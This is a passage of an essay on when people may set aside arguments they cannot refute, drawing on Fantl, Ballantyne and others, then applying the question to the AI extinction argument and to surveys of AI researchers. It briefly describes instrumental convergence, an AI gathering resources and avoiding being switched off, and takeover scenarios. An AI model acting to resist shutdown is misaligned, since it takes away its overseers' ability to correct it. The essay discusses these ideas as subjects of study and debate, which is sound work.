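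Simpson (2024), in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, tries to avoid this choice by denying that someone who knows something can thereby know that all evidence against it is misleading. He imagines a student, Elena, who knows from her teacher that there will be an exam tomorrow. She also realises that if a trustworthy friend told her the exam was off, she could not reasonably conclude that the friend was mistaken. So Elena knows about the exam but can't dismiss all possible evidence against it. Simpson's case is persuasive, because people can seldom rule out in advance all evidence against the things they ordinarily know.

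Harman also leaves open whether people may avoid evidence while they still have the knowledge it would undermine. If I know that Tom is guilty, may I refuse to watch the recording, or take a pill that would stop me from changing my mind? Salow (2024), in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, answers by distinguishing two situations. In the more common one, people who believe something also expect not to meet strong evidence against it. Someone who reads in the *Times* that Arsenal beat Chelsea expects the *Guardian* to report the same result, and so has no reason to avoid the *Guardian*.

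More rarely, people do think that they might meet strong contrary evidence. Salow argues that they should stay open to it because, if it turned out to go strongly against their view, there would be a good chance that they were wrong. Salow's example is a traveller who picks up a suitcase, guesses that it weighs 15 kg, and reasonably believes that it weighs between 12 and 18 kg. Somebody offers to say whether it weighs more than 17.5 kg. A dogmatic traveller would choose not to ask, reasoning that a "no" would change nothing and a "yes" would shake a true belief. But the answer matters only if the suitcase does weigh more than 17.5 kg, and supposing it does, the traveller isn't sure that it weighs less than 18 kg, so the belief that the answer would shake might be false.

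### Fantl's argument

Fantl thinks Harman's answer is right for surprising evidence, such as an unexpected recording. Fantl's book is about arguments that people should have expected. He claims that on controversial subjects, people can continue to know something after meeting an argument against it, even if they can't find a flaw in the argument.

He first defines people as open-minded towards an argument if they meet three conditions. Prejudice, fear and wishful thinking do not incline them against it. They are not disposed to break the rules of careful inquiry without good reason, for example by listening to only one side. And they are willing to change their confidence significantly if they spend enough time on the argument, find each step compelling and cannot find a flaw. Someone who fails the third condition is closed-minded, however calmly and carefully they have studied the argument.

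Fantl illustrates the definition with the shooting of President Kennedy. Conspiracy theorists argue that Lee Harvey Oswald's rifle took 2.3 seconds to reload and fire, so three shots would have taken 6.9 seconds, while the official account allows only 5.6. The standard reply is that the clock starts at the first shot, which leaves two intervals totalling 4.6 seconds. If a conspiracy theorist agrees that this reply looks right and has no answer to it, but refuses to become any less confident, it would be odd for that person to claim to have an open mind. By the same definition, Alexander is closed-minded about arguments that the Early Bronze Age was quite different from the textbook account. Fantl does not intend the word as an insult, since he thinks people should be closed-minded towards some arguments.

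His case that knowledge can survive has four steps.

1. If people without special training know something controversial, there could easily be an argument against it in which they would find no flaw.
2. If there could easily be such an argument, actually meeting one sometimes makes no difference to whether they know.
3. People without special training do know some controversial things, and not just barely.
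4. So they sometimes still know them after meeting an argument in which they can find no flaw.

Fantl calls the first step the Principle of Modesty. Every side of a controversy has clever people with an interest in arguing for it, and they often use methods that outsiders can't check. Since people can fail to find the flaw even in arguments for the claim that nothing moves, they should expect the same to happen with arguments about vaccines or the Holocaust. Fantl quotes Thomas Kelly, who treats this as a search for the best explanation. A person who finds no flaw in an argument should not change their mind if their own limitations explain that failure better than the truth of the conclusion does. Kelly considers this an unusually modest kind of dogmatism.

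Fantl uses an example from *The Lord of the Rings* to support the claim that expected arguments often make no difference. Sam Gamgee looks into a magic mirror, sees his home in ruins and wants to go back at once. The elf queen Galadriel reminds him that he already knew such things might be happening when he decided to travel on. If Sam's decision took that possibility into account, learning that it has come true need not change his decision. Similarly, someone who knows that vaccines do not cause autism, and who also knows that persuasive people argue otherwise, has already allowed for books like the one they have just read.

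Fantl's argument depends most on the claim that outsiders know some controversial things, and he defends this claim less fully than the rest. He points out that laypeople have very strong support for many beliefs outside their expertise, such as that the earth goes round the sun, and he sees no reason why controversy must always destroy such support. Even philosophers who think that disagreement should usually make people less confident try to leave room for firm beliefs on some disputed questions. This shows that people can know controversial things, but not which controversial beliefs count as knowledge. Fantl leaves most of that question to other philosophers.

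Fantl then argues that people should do whatever their knowledge gives them a decisive reason to do. If you know that a glass contains petrol, for example, you should not drink from it. Likewise, if you know that an argument is misleading, you normally have a decisive reason not to let it reduce your confidence, so you should be closed-minded towards it. He adds that it is often wrong to debate such an argument with a closed mind, because doing so may require pretending to be open to persuasion, though this concerns how to treat other people rather than what to believe.

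The philosopher Jessica Brown describes a possible counterexample in which a surgeon knows that she should remove the left kidney but should still check the patient's records before operating. Fantl replies that people can't sensibly rely on a fact and discount it at the same time, as in "It's seaworthy and I'd better check whether it's seaworthy." He allows that a person may need more evidence to know something when the stakes are high. This seems a fair description of the surgeon, who would probably say that she wants to check because she needs to be sure.

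### Why amateurs may be safer than experts

Fantl draws a surprising consequence from Bayes' rule. In his version, the probability that an argument's conclusion is false, given that a reader found no flaw in the argument, is

P(false given no flaw found) = P(no flaw found if false) × P(false) / P(no flaw found)

Suppose that an amateur and an expert both start 99% sure that a conclusion is false, that knowing this requires being at least 95% sure, and that neither can find a flaw in the argument for it. The amateur would fail to find a flaw 60% of the time whether the conclusion was true or false, so the amateur's probability that it is false stays at 0.6 × 0.99 / 0.6, or 99%, and the amateur still knows. The expert would fail 80% of the time if the conclusion was true but only 5% of the time if it was false, so the expert's probability falls to 0.05 × 0.99 / 0.0575, or about 86%, which is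 too low for knowledge. These invented numbers illustrate why Fantl thinks amateurs can dismiss an argument in circumstances where experts can't.

He does not mean that ignorance makes people more reliable. Experts find flaws in most bad arguments, so they rarely end up in this position, and amateurs have more difficulty acquiring knowledge. His view also applies only to amateurs who lack the skill to judge the evidence in the opposing argument but can judge the evidence for their own belief. For example, someone who can't evaluate temperature records but has good reason to trust climate scientists can dismiss a technical argument against global warming. Without this condition, amateurs would have to distrust their own reasons as much as their opponents'.

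A case that Fantl adapts from Todd Dilling shows that you can't always keep your knowledge when you lack the expertise to assess the evidence against it. A surgeon tells you that you have fractured a bone in your wrist. While you wait for a second opinion from your employer's doctor, you see your X-ray on the desk with a note that there is no visible fracture, and you can't see one either. You have no training in reading X-rays, but you no longer know that you have a fracture, because this evidence is surprising if the surgeon was right. If you had been certain that your employer's doctor would produce something to make you doubt the surgeon, the X-ray would not have been surprising, and you could still have known that you had a fracture.

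Fantl also denies this protection to knowledge that rests only on a lack of contrary evidence. People may know that no mammal has 37 legs because nobody has ever seen one that does. Anyone who then sees such an animal can't dismiss the sighting by saying they lack the expertise to judge it, because they relied on the same kind of evidence to conclude that there were none.

### Ballantyne's objections

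Nathan Ballantyne published objections to Fantl's book in 2024, and Fantl replied. They agree that people can sometimes dismiss an argument and keep their knowledge. Ballantyne's example is an article by scientists paid by the tobacco industry, who claim that nobody has shown that smoking causes cancer. A reader may not see what is wrong with the article and still know that smoking causes cancer. But Ballantyne thinks the reader keeps this knowledge because they know what other experts believe and who paid for the article, not because they lack the skill to find the flaw.

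Ballantyne particularly doubts the role Fantl gives to a feeling of obviousness. Fantl holds that some claims feel so obviously true or false that the feeling can provide knowledge, as when a person hears of an atrocity and knows at once that it was wrong. Ballantyne answers that such a feeling is reliable only if exposure to enough of the relevant facts has trained it. An amateur's feelings about a specialised subject lack this training, so they are right only by luck.

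Ballantyne also imagines an amateur who realises that experts would have to become less confident if they found no flaw in the argument. The amateur can stay confident only by never having done the work, and wonders why laziness should entitle anyone to that. In a sharper version of the problem, from one reviewer of the book, an expert and a novice both know something, then both meet an argument against it in which neither can find a flaw. The expert loses the knowledge, but the novice apparently keeps it, even while watching the expert lose it.

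Fantl replies that amateurs can instead reason that they would probably find the argument convincing either way, that they still know its conclusion is false, and that an expert could presumably find the mistake. He points out that laypeople often have very strong evidence besides feelings of obviousness. But he grants that an amateur who learns that an expert failed to find a flaw may no longer know that the conclusion is false. This concession is sensible and answers the reviewer's case.

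The two also disagree about what an open mind is. Ballantyne suggests that it may be just a willingness to keep thinking about an argument, with no commitment to accept its conclusion if one finds no flaw. Fantl answers that a scholar could study Zeno for a lifetime while being completely unwilling to conclude that nothing moves, and nobody would call that scholar open-minded about motion.

Ballantyne's most practical complaint is that people can't always tell whether they know something or only think they do. Anyone who follows Fantl's advice while mistaken about this will ignore the arguments that could have corrected them. Fantl compares his principle to the rule that a dish without peanuts is safe for someone with a peanut allergy. The rule is true even though a cook who wrongly thinks a dish has no peanuts may kill a guest. The comparison defends the principle, but a cook can read the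 list of ingredients, and people with controversial beliefs often have nothing similar to check. Fantl says that his book is not a complete guide to what to believe.

### Does anyone know that AI will not destroy humanity?

Fantl and Ballantyne do not discuss the AI extinction argument, so applying their ideas to it goes beyond their claims. To reject it without finding the flaw, as one can reject a proof that 1 = 0, a reader would have to know that AI will not destroy humanity, and probably no one knows that.

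People know that things move because they see it happen every day. Nobody has seen what happens after someone builds an AI far more capable than humans, because nobody has built one. AI has not destroyed humanity so far, but this is a lack of evidence against the belief that it won't, like the lack of sightings of a mammal with 37 legs. It also comes from systems less capable than the ones the argument is about.

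Some people find the idea of extinction by machine absurd. Ballantyne's objection to feelings of obviousness applies most strongly here, because no amateur or expert has had experience with superintelligence that could train such a feeling. Expert testimony also can't protect an amateur's knowledge as it does with climate change or smoking, because AI experts disagree about the danger. By Fantl's own concession, amateurs may lose whatever knowledge they had when they learn that some of these experts find the case for extinction convincing.

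A low probability of extinction also isn't enough for someone to know that it won't happen. People who accept the AI researchers' median estimate of 5%, for example, can't claim to know this. Many philosophers think that even someone with one ticket in a million-ticket lottery doesn't know that it will lose. Fantl's remark about high stakes makes the claim to know even harder to defend, because human extinction is at stake.

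Someone might still know that AI will not destroy humanity because they know that one of the argument's steps is false. For example, a computer scientist could conceivably prove that nobody can build a superintelligence. But that person would have found the flaw, so they would not need to dismiss the argument without finding one.

Moore's reversal is also weaker against an argument whose steps are only likely. A weather forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance has not necessarily made a mistake if the day stays dry. Likewise, even if AI never harms anyone, the reasoning behind the extinction argument may have been good given what people knew. The argument would have been misleading in Fantl's sense, because its conclusion was false, but it might have no flaw to find.

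People who are sure that AI will destroy humanity can also appeal to Fantl's principle. If they knew that it would, they could dismiss every reassuring argument without finding its mistake. But they can't see the future any better than their opponents can, and even MIRI's leaders are expressing great confidence rather than knowledge. The principle helps only people who already know the answer, so outsiders can't use it to decide between the two camps.

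Salow's reasoning applies to someone so sure that AI is harmless that they refuse to open *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If they believe the book contains no strong evidence, reading it doesn't threaten their view. If they think it might contain strong evidence, they should admit that, if it does, their view might be wrong.

### What Alexander's stance needs and what it gives

To adopt epistemic learned helplessness, readers need only a good reason to think that false arguments about AI would convince them about as often as true ones. They can learn this by testing their own judgement, even if they don't know how AI will turn out.

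People who respond with epistemic learned helplessness aren't entitled to say that the AI extinction argument is wrong, or that there must be a mistake in it somewhere, because by their own account they can't tell. They can only decline to change their probability of extinction, so someone who already thought extinction was likely has to go on thinking so.

In ancient history, Alexander could refuse to be persuaded because he distrusted his own judgment, and the professors' agreement also justified him in saying that Velikovsky was wrong. On AI, most readers have only the first reason. They can reasonably say "I can't judge this, so I'm staying where I was," but if they say "it's obviously wrong, even if I can't see why," they are claiming knowledge of a future that nobody has observed.

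## Is the AI extinction argument the kind one should distrust?

Scott Alexander stopped trusting arguments about ancient history because several of them had fooled him. Few people have had that experience with AI, so anyone who wants to set the AI extinction argument aside needs some other reason to think that convincingness misleads in this field. Four features would make it likely:

- Reality gives little feedback, so people don't find out which of their judgements were wrong and can't learn to judge better.
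- People define the important concepts loosely, so a word can change its meaning between one step and the next.
- Advocates have had more practice than critics, so the side that argues better may only be the side that has argued more.
- Agreement brings friends, jobs or respect, which gives people a reason to be convinced that has nothing to do with the argument.

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) makes an unusually full case that arguments about AI risk have such features. Estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070 make him uneasy because he distrusts the way people discover and spread the arguments, the community that produces them, and long chains of reasoning that use imperfect concepts.

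### Which arguments people discover and spread

Sempere saw a small, intelligent community that had spent a lot of time producing arguments for worrying about advanced AI, and no community that had worked as hard on arguments against. His colleagues on the forecasting team Samotsvety compared this with Christian apologetics, since Christianity has many more full-time defenders than opponents. People who hear the case for AI risk and think the chance can't be more than one in a million usually go and do something else. They may include neuroscientists and machine learning engineers with relevant knowledge. They would probably give a poor reason if asked on the spot, one that believers can easily answer, but they might have a much better one after years of work.

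One of the forecasters recalled Thomas Aquinas's five proofs of God, which are hard to understand and, once understood, hard to fault. Another pointed out that defenders of evolution, who were right, also had a large stock of ready answers to creationists. A lopsided debate therefore does not prove that the stronger side is wrong, but it makes "I looked at the arguments and one side clearly won" a weaker reason for belief.

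*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes Philip Trammell on how such departures can make believers too confident. People hear a first round of arguments, and the unconvinced leave. The rest hear a second round, and so on. After a few rounds, most people who know the deeper arguments are believers, because only those who accepted the earlier ones stayed to hear them.

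Suppose an argument has ten steps and each listener independently accepts each step with probability 0.9. About 35% of listeners will accept the whole argument. The other 65% will reject it at different steps, each of which nine listeners in ten would accept. A believer who meets these sceptics one at a time will find that almost everyone thinks each sceptic's objection is mistaken, even if the argument's conclusion is false. Sempere had heard enthusiasts say that every newcomer rejects AI doom for a different reason, and that they can win newcomers over, but only by talking to each one individually.

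The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn took Trammell's idea further in an online exchange that Noosphere89 reproduces. A weak early step in an argument drives away more of the people who would have criticised the later steps, so a movement can face fewer objections because part of its case is bad. Advance-fee fraud works similarly, since an implausible first email puts off everyone except the people most likely to pay. An abrasive leader can have the same effect, because fewer critics bother to read him. 1a3orn thinks belief systems can develop this structure without anyone intending it.

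According to Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, 1a3orn's essay *On Those Undefeatable Arguments for AI Doom* suggests that people believe in inevitable doom more because the idea is a compelling meme than because of any particular argument. Gyges also says the essay makes a good case that having many arguments is no merit in itself. This second point is right if a community that went looking for arguments would have found plenty whether or not the belief was true. The first is weaker, because true ideas can also spread well. It gives readers a reason to discount the belief's popularity, but not to think the belief is false.

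The experience of a LessWrong user called Raemon seems to count against all this. Raemon was hesitant at first, able to imagine clever arguments for AI risk being convincing without being true, which is essentially epistemic learned helplessness. Over four years, Raemon read replies from critics, including the economist Robin Hanson, and thought they didn't seem to understand or address the main points. This helped change Raemon's mind. Noosphere89 accepts that bad replies are some evidence for an argument, but thinks selection is so strong that arguments can provide only a little evidence. Trammell's account also predicts that believers will find most critics unimpressive whether or not AI is dangerous.

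Someone who replied to Sempere thought that people had, if anything, put more effort into arguing against AI risk than for it, but that most of this work was shallow, at the level of a newspaper column. They also argued that an imbalance in effort matters less in an old debate, because a tenfold difference affects the search for the thousandth argument less than the search for the tenth. This is plausible, but it assumes that the people searching would have recognised a good objection when they found one.

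The imbalance has also shrunk since 2023. Gyges lists years of critical writing, including the blog of the AI researcher Beren Millidge and a site arguing that AI is easy to control. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) answers Alexander at length. Pinker had declined Alexander's challenge to a public debate with money at stake because he considered competitive debates a poor way to seek the truth. Alexander agreed with him about debates in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), which is consistent with his earlier essay on how skilled arguers can prove anything.

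### Pressure to agree

Sempere had taken part in ESPR, a rationality camp for young people, and thought that cutting people off from their normal lives made them much more receptive to strange ideas, true or false. He noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety researchers live, often came to think that AI was more dangerous. He suspected that leading figures there treated high estimates of the danger as the rational ones, which gave newcomers a social reason to accept them.

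Sempere's harshest evidence comes from a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, the organisation that Alexander's friend had admired for teaching people to believe arguments. The co-founder, who had since left, accused the centre of mostly hiding its aim, which was to make people afraid of AI in a particular way and perhaps recruit them to projects like MIRI's. An instructor at the camp told Sempere that the camp had separated from the centre after 2019 and had tried to reduce such problems. Another person who had attended two of the centre's workshops replied to Sempere that neither seemed dishonest, but that the accusation was sadly realistic.

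A smaller example shows the pressure more clearly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had broken the case for AI catastrophe into stages and estimated the probability of each, which tends to produce a lower overall estimate. Nate Soares argued that this method is biased. Sempere thought Soares might be right, but he also gave some weight to the possibility that the estimates are low because catastrophe really does require several things to go wrong. He felt pressure in his circle to treat the matter as settled. The person who had attended the workshops agreed that Soares's argument was good but shouldn't be treated as a conclusive refutation.

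But there is also pressure in the other direction. The same person found the idea of AI killing everyone weird, and thought that most of society discouraged people from taking it seriously. Spending time with others who discussed it calmly made it easier to weigh the arguments instead of dismissing them as science fiction. So moving to the Bay Area could raise people's estimates either by exposing them to pressure or by freeing them from it. If their estimates fell again after they moved away, though they still had the same information, pressure in the Bay Area would be a more likely explanation for the rise, but the opposite pressure at home could also have caused the fall.

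### Chains of reasoning with imperfect concepts

Even the name of the conclusion, "doom", is ambiguous. People in the AI debate often ask for one another's "p(doom)", the probability of doom, and *Varieties of doom* criticizes the term for combining several different ideas. Two people who both say 12% may still disagree widely if one means extinction and the other includes a future in which humans survive without power.

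Some of the argument's concepts are also loose. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of "goal-directedness". Economic pressure, the way training works and certain mathematical arguments may each favour goal-directed AI, but not necessarily in the same sense of the term. A reader could then accept every step even though the conclusion didn't follow, because the word's meaning had changed between steps. MIRI reduces this risk by defining goal-oriented behaviour explicitly, but readers still have to check that each step uses that definition.

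Sempere illustrates the problem with a tax on the value of land. Some economists recommend this tax because they think it can't distort anyone's decisions, since the supply of land is fixed and a site's value doesn't depend on what its owner does. The reasoning seems sound and has persuaded many people, but "the value of the land" is a less exact idea than it sounds. Somebody has to measure what the land would be worth without its buildings, and that measurement may introduce inefficiency. Sempere thinks such problems get worse in forecasts that look ten or thirty years ahead.

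AI has also changed since people first worked out the concepts. MIRI and others began their work in the 2000s, and the early arguments that Sempere absorbed seemed to be about an idealised mathematical reasoner, or a far more powerful version of Eurisko, an early program that devised its own rules of thumb. Today's systems learn from enormous amounts of data. Sempere was unsure which of the old fears still applied, so he lowered his estimate. The person who defended the Bay Area drew the opposite conclusion, that modern AI is more dangerous because engineers understand and control so little of its inner workings. Both responses sound reasonable, and an outsider has no obvious way to choose between them.

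He accepts that an arbitrarily powerful AI would be a great danger, but not that this reveals much about the systems of the next few years, which might show the same dangers in milder forms. The researcher Katja Grace has suspected that people thinking about AI risk have a related habit of treating any nonzero force as if it were unlimited. For example, if there is some pressure to build AI with goals, they would assume that such AI will appear almost at once. Grace acknowledged that this description might well be unfair.

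In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that nearly every chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* opens with an allegory or is fiction, which makes the book's premises hard to identify. A parable can clarify an abstract point, but readers may find the story convincing and, without noticing, transfer that feeling to the claim about AI.

### Hume and the lack of feedback

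The funder Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest on how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. One entrant argued for greater doubt, drawing on the 18th-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who held that people learn what causes what from experience and can't work it out by reasoning alone. "A sufficiently intelligent AI would cause a catastrophe" is a claim about cause and effect. Nobody has any experience of superintelligence, so on Hume's view nobody has grounds to be confident about what it would do.

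Hume also distrusted the feeling of being convinced. When he was convinced of a principle, he wrote, "it is only an idea, which strikes more strongly upon me". The probability someone assigns to an idea may likewise only measure how strongly it strikes them. In an essay on commerce, Hume warned against making arguments too fine or chains of consequences too long, because he thought something was sure to happen that would upset the reasoning.

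The entrant also drew on Hume's history of England, in which events depended on complex circumstances that nobody at the time could have grasped. Similarly, no blacksmith in 1450 could have predicted the semiconductor. The entrant thought such examples showed how bad people are at forecasting, though believers in radical change often use them to argue that strange forecasts should be taken seriously. The essay concludes only that people should hold strong views about AI less firmly, not that AI is safe or that they should stop working on safety.

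A reader of the essay pointed out that greater doubt also counts against very low estimates. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of later having good reason to put the probability of doom at 5% should already put it at 0.5% or more, because 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. So a follower of Hume can't be confident either that the danger is negligible or that it is overwhelming.

This kind of doubt, taken too far, would rule out expecting any new technology. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi has said that forecasts of AI smarter than humans by 2030 are baseless, because nobody can say exactly which operations such a machine would need to carry out. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, objects that people can rarely give exact instructions for a machine before somebody has invented it, so by her standard they could never expect an invention before it arrived.

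A commenter who replied to Barnett and colleagues gave a different defence of reasoning without direct evidence. If an argument implies that some dangerous behaviour might not appear until AI is very capable, the commenter said, it makes little sense to object that nobody has seen the behaviour yet. This is a fair defence of the extinction argument, but it means people would have to judge the argument before the most useful feedback arrived. In the persuasion experiments, people learned whom to distrust only when someone told them the right answers, and nobody can yet do that for AI extinction.

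### Sempere's doubts about his own case

Sempere acknowledges several weaknesses in his own essay. Trying to put a vague unease into words can lead to inventing reasons for it. Some of his points are controversial, and others are obvious. He was also reacting largely to a worldview that he had encountered between 2016 and 2019 and not fully absorbed, and that perhaps nobody still held. He still wanted to give the unease some weight, apart from the reasons he had found for it.

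He also worried that he might have made himself unable to learn from anyone's arguments about AI, which is the main danger of distrusting a whole field. He thought he could still learn from successful predictions, from people he trusted for other reasons, and from his own investigations, such as trying the latest AI systems. He said he would hate for his essay to be subject to the selection it describes. It had taken him perhaps a few days to write, and the AI safety community could easily spend weeks arguing against it.

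He still didn't dismiss the danger. He gave a 40% chance that advanced, power-seeking AI would become possible and affordable by 2070, and about a 10% chance of doom. He thought estimates of 70% or more were probably wrong, but that the difference didn't matter much in practice, though it made him somewhat keener on measures such as bunkers, which would help in many kinds of disaster.

If all the doom in these figures comes from such AI, they imply a 25% chance of doom once such AI is possible (0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25). The 40% already looks low. Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that a mathematician working with Anthropic's AI system Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. If the 40% rose to nearly 100% and nothing else changed, Sempere's 10% would rise to nearly 25%. His reasons for distrusting the arguments would be as good as before,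 but his estimate would be much more alarming.

Some readers had already allowed for problems like his. One, who worked at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, found the arguments persuasive, deferred partly to alarmed experts, and then lowered the resulting estimate to about 5% because of such worries. The same reader noted that this method gives experts a reason to exaggerate if they expect listeners to discount what they say. Another asked why so many people choose 5% and hardly anyone chooses 0.1%, and suspected that people who say 5% just mean "can't rule it out".

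### Do the believers have better habits?

A commenter who had chosen a career in AI safety applied Alexander's idea to AI in a comment on Ryan Briggs's post about AI messiahs. The commenter wrote that most people respond to complicated arguments, such as those about AI risk, with epistemic learned helplessness because they have heard many similar arguments that turned out to be wrong, or convincing arguments on both sides. The commenter thought this response was often good, but that in extreme cases it made people too modest about their own reasoning.

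The commenter belonged to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good, and admitted that its members, like religious fundamentalists, take weird ideas seriously. But the commenter claimed that effective altruists check those ideas better. They practise calibration, which means learning to be right about 70% of the time when they feel 70% sure. They also think for longer and encourage scepticism. The commenter would discuss an idea with colleagues, post it publicly and invite people to attack it, expecting to reach the right answer eventually or at least to find that the question was too tricky to settle.

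The commenter wrote that "from the inside" the community is clearly better at this than most groups that have expected the end of the world. The obvious reply is that those groups probably felt the same about themselves, but the commenter rejected it as another case of excessive modesty. That may be a good answer for a member, who has watched the checking happen, but outsiders haven't seen it, so they aren't being modest when they ask for evidence.

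The other claim made for the believers comes from an argument on LessWrong. One user complained that MIRI seemed more than 99% sure of doom because of a deep insight into intelligence, yet made no unusual predictions about what would happen first. Someone who foresaw an asteroid strike, the user argued, should be able to say where in the sky to look. Another user replied that believers had made many predictions that set them apart from people who expected no general AI in their lifetimes. Few of their predictions set them apart from people who expect powerful AI to turn out well, this user said, but those optimists had made few distinguishing predictions either. The user added that believers had exposed their views to attack more than their critics had, by writing down models and arguments, while the critics mostly looked for flaws.

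Outsiders can check part of this by reading the published models and the objections beneath them. Open Philanthropy also ran a contest that offered large prizes to people who might change its mind. But inviting objections doesn't show that a group responds to them well. Aquinas, for example, opened each question in his *Summa Theologica* with objections to his own answer. Another LessWrong user complained that anyone who wants to argue against doom first has to construct the case for it, because no believer has stated all the assumptions. That seems too harsh, since Carlsmith tried to set out the case in stages, but it shows that people disagree about how open the believers are.

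Forecasts are a better check because they can be compared with what happened. Williams recounts that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who have records of unusually accurate prediction, gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July of that year. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario of AI progress up to 2026 that has turned out to be surprisingly accurate. He later led the team behind *AI 2027*, a forecast with two endings, in one of which AI exterminates humanity. Williams, who is sceptical about imminent superintelligence, thinks the believers have predicted AI capabilities better than many of their critics have.

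This is the best outside evidence for the commenter's claim about better habits, though people may remember Kokotajlo's scenario partly because it did well. The record of MIRI's early writing is more mixed. The user who criticized its predictions said it expected clever algorithms to matter more than computing power, and the user who defended it replied that algorithms account for about half the progress. More importantly, these forecasts were about what AI would be able to do. Being right about that should make outsiders take the believers more seriously on how fast AI will improve, but it is much weaker evidence that they can tell whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

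### The same doubts about reassuring arguments

The third premise is roughly true for most outsiders. They get little feedback on questions about superintelligence, and the concepts are loose enough for mistakes to go unnoticed. Believers' advantage in practice at arguing the issue is smaller than it was in 2023, and the social pressure on readers depends on the people around them.

But the premise applies to the whole field, including the arguments that AI will be safe. Those arguments also concern machines that nobody has built and use words such as "control" and "goal". People who build AI for a living have an obvious interest in finding them convincing. Williams knows of no knockdown argument against the prospect of imminent superintelligence and concludes that sceptics must accept that the believers might be right.

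Alexander does not apply epistemic learned helplessness to AI risk. According to Pinker, he has put the probability that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. This is consistent with his essay, because he knows the field well enough to have co-written *AI 2027*. A reader who knows as little about AI as Alexander knew about the Bronze Age has equally good reason to set aside his arguments and Pinker's.

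## What to rely on once the argument is set aside

A reader who sets the AI extinction argument aside still needs some other basis for estimating the probability. AI has no experts equivalent to Alexander's professors of archaeology, who could check their theories against excavated evidence, but AI researchers, forecasters, investors and people who test AI systems each know something relevant. If their knowledge gives little support to the claim that AI will probably destroy humanity, the fourth premise holds and the reader can keep doubting that claim.

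### AI researchers

The best-known figure, the median of 5%, comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. According to Kestin and Soares, 1,321 of them answered the question that produced this figure, which asked about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions adopt the perspective of people who already fear extinction. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, but only about one in seven responded, and those who shared Dietterich's view may have been less likely to. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts defends the wording by pointing out that everyone who completed the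 survey considered outcomes like extinction in two different ways, and that three of the four versions of the question produced a median of 5% and the other 10%. This is a good reply to the charge that a single loaded sentence produced the result, but it doesn't address who chose to respond.

The 10% came from the version about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. That is only one of the ways AI could bring about such an outcome, so it can't be more probable than AI causing that outcome in any way. Different researchers answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but a profession with a settled view would not have given the narrower event the higher figure. It is safer to read the 5% as "unlikely, but not negligible" than as a measurement.

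Researchers at University College London instead asked AI researchers an open question about their worries. According to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), very few mentioned extinction, and misinformation, job losses and surveillance were more typical answers. This is compatible with the 2023 survey, because someone may well think a risk is worth guarding against but not mention it when asked what worries them.

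More recent evidence is mostly about what researchers want or what individuals fear. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Someone could want that whether they put the chance of extinction at 2% or 50%, so the survey can't replace the figures from 2023. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a real risk that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to help develop ways of deliberately slowing it, but their statement does not mention extinction.

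Some of their colleagues did mention it in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of acting irresponsibly. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) collects the estimates that followed. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

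People who speak out after resigning are not a random sample, and their estimates are probably higher than average. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists a wider range of named estimates, from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, with Yoshua Bengio at 20%. The people listed don't all mean the same thing by "doom", but different definitions are unlikely to explain a ten-thousandfold difference. A reader who defers to one eminent scientist will therefore get an answer that depends largely on which scientist they choose.

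Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such percentages aren't based on data, and that a figure like Hubinger's 10% makes a guess look scientific. She is right that nobody calculated it from past cases, but the same is true of LeCun's figure. Her objection is a reason to ignore the exact numbers on both sides, but it isn't evidence that extinction is less likely.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) suggests that unfamiliarity with AI safety concepts is one source of the disagreement. In its survey of 111 AI experts, those least familiar with these concepts were also the least concerned. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off whatever its final goal. That idea is the last step of the extinction argument, so most of these experts may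 have rejected the argument without encountering one of its main parts.

Believers can conclude that experts are sceptical because they haven't done the reading. But if sceptics leave before they hear the later arguments, as Trammell suggests, their doubt could explain why they are unfamiliar with them. Testing which explanation is right would require teaching the concepts to a random group of unconcerned experts and counting how many changed their minds.

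A more basic difference is that AI researchers, unlike archaeologists, judge the dangers of superintelligence partly by weighing the same arguments as everyone else. They know how to build and train AI systems, but none of them has ever examined a superintelligence. An outsider who adopts their median estimate still gets a risk of about 5%. Fantl concedes that such an outsider may not be entitled to dismiss an argument in which experts have found no flaw.

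### Forecasters

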